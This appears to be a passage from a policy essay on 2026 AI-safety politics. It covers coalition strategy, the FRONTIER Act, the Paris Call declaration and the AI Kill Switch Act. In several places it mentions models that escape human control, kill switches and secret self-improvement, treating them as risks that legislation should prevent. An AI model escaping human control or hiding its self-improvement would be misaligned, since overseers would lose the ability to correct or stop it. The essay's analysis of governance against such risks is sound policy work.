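Leicht thinks the safety groups bet that public concern about AI is growing and will bring them better offers later. He thinks they also bet on an alliance with child-safety groups, labour unions and populists of the left and right, formed to defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Such an alliance is very good at blocking legislation. But he argues that most of its members would never give up state laws in return for rules about catastrophic risk, so the safety groups cannot easily get it to support a bill of their own.

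This criticism is convincing because people can reject a measure for unrelated reasons. Senators could reject the moratorium without agreeing on what the states should do with their freedom, but they would have to agree on a law's text to pass it. Still, Leicht admits that the draft was probably never going to pass, and he doesn't show that a narrower coalition would have had enough votes.

The safety groups also had good reason to protect state laws, which federal officials don't control. Within a month of the draft's release, the administration had forced Anthropic's models offline and won the FTC case. If the groups had given up those laws, they would have had to rely on whoever held the White House for at least part of the three years.

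### What became of the bill

On 23 July the same six members introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its rules on audits, incident reports and risk management vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The new bill would still override state laws that impose new duties on developers about transparency, audits and incident reporting. But states would keep their authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors, according to BillTrack50. This override appears narrower than the first draft's, which gives some support to the bet that the offer would improve.

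It would also let the commerce secretary order a company to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover models still in training, which a power over releases would not. It is close to the power the restraint camp lacks, but the office that acted against Anthropic in June would hold it.

The bill's sponsors haven't settled what the power is for. Obernolte says the bill will protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States the global leader in AI. Those goals conflict if the most dangerous model is also the one that keeps America ahead, and the commerce secretary would then have to choose between them.

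The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. The part of the bargain concerning CAISI was already in the separate bill that a House committee approved in June. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists that bill as the AI Security and Innovation Act. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety groups still had no federal law, and the states had kept their powers.

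### Going it alone

If each camp pursues its own policy tools, no camp has to give opponents a tool they could use against it or mislead its own supporters. This works best where a camp already has the votes, as supporters of transparency did in California and Illinois. It works badly for measures that need a national government's power. For example, advocates of a halt can pay for research on how to track chips, but they can't compel Nvidia to say who bought its chips.

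Separate campaigns also provoke each other. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's transparency law, lost his Democratic primary for Congress in 2026 after a safety-aligned fund spent heavily to support him and an industry-backed fund spent heavily to oppose him. Leicht puts the spending on Bores's side at $19 million. One race is weak evidence, especially since the winner, Micah Lasher, had been the favourite from the start. But Leicht reports that the fight has led party leaders to advise members to take no position on AI, which hurts every camp that wants a law.

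He proposes more separate organisations, including some that call for a pause, each making the case for safety to a different audience. That would let people be honest about what they want. It would also produce more public disagreement among them, which he considers healthy because nobody yet knows which safety policy is best.

### The Paris Call

In international politics, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is an example of broad agreement without settled aims. President Emmanuel Macron of France announced it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting he hosted for about fifty political leaders, company chiefs and researchers, most of whom attended by video.

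The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also listed ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society groups. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the earlier list.

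Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, though the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. Its main promises leave a good deal to the signatories:

| Promise | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|
| Developers will build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use | When they must use them |
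| Developers will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who judges what is appropriate |
| Signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format | Who decides what is sensitive |
| Signatories will share information about serious incidents | Whether to create a body for this, which they will only explore |
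| Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels | When the channels will open |

The declaration also commits its signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose own government did not join, that promise adds little in the United States until Congress or an agency writes such standards.

Even the text took time to settle. Canada's copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas where results are urgently needed. The copies from the Dutch government and the French presidency (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026) add "verification". Canada may have published an earlier draft, but the added word matters a good deal because verification would let outsiders check a promise instead of taking it on trust.

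The signatories partly addressed the question of goals by opening with a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". An accelerationist could easily accept that aim, but ControlAI could not, at least for superintelligence. A declaration that leaves the aims open can still favour one camp, because signatories have to give some reason for signing.

The Paris Call is still worth having. Shared test methods would let a small country use results it couldn't afford to produce, and a developer with a working shutdown mechanism can stop faster than one without. But the Call was announced after a day of talks and required very little of its signatories, and its benefits to them are roughly as modest.

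### Agreeing on what to prevent

The Paris signatories agreed mostly on what they want to avoid, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control. Camps could write into law the outcomes an agency exists to prevent and leave open what future it should bring about.

Agreement is most solid when it rejects something that no camp's plans depend on. In September 2026 Amodei told the UN Security Council that countries could begin with narrow agreements everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Nobody in the AI debate wants such weapons. However, governments that reject the same outcome can still refuse to let anyone else check on them. At the same meeting, the United States rejected international controls while China called for shared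 governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

Democrats and Republicans have also found some agreement about AI models that get out of control. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. People who disagree about most other AI questions can support both bills, because requiring companies to be able to shut down a model doesn't commit anyone to shutting one down.

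According to Xinhua, Sam Altman told the Security Council that before companies build a system, they should have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Yudkowsky could accept almost all of that. But OpenAI is still building frontier models, so Altman presumably thinks it can meet the condition, while Yudkowsky wants such work to stop. They disagree about what counts as strong evidence and who should judge it, which is most of what a law would have to settle.

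The camps also mean different things when they reject secret, rapid self-improvement. *Common Ground* calls for governments to watch for it. People who want a halt object to the self-improvement itself, so an announcement from the company wouldn't reassure them. Others object mainly to the secrecy. Someone whose priority is keeping the US ahead may want a company to tell the US government everything while keeping the work secret from China, and may see no problem if the government runs the secret project. A duty to tell a named federal office when AI systems start doing most of a company's research would cover what the camps agree on, but it would not settle what the office should do next.

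People reject rule by a small group more readily than any other outcome, but they define it least clearly. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reports that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that concentration of power was one of three major threats, and that AI developers also warned there about power in too few hands. For Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, the small group is billionaire investors and executives. An accelerationist is more likely to mean regulators, and a China hawk means the Communist Party. The restraint camp might itself need to put a few officials in charge of the world's chips.

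The Paris Call cites that Security Council meeting as groundwork but never mentions concentration of power. A clause restricting it would have limited the signatories themselves.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has the opposite problem. Its warnings range from engineered pandemics and the manipulation of children to mass unemployment and human rights violations. Most people would like to prevent all of these, but an agency with that list as its mission could justify almost any action, and a new director could choose the parts that suited the president.

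Camps can check whether they agree by asking what each would have to stop doing. Winter and Bullock propose forbidding officials from using AI systems that fail to refuse illegal orders in tests. Their proposal does fairly well on this check because it would restrict whichever camp governs, and a court or inspector could tell whether officials had obeyed. A general promise to prevent the concentration of power restricts nobody as long as each camp thinks the danger comes from someone else.
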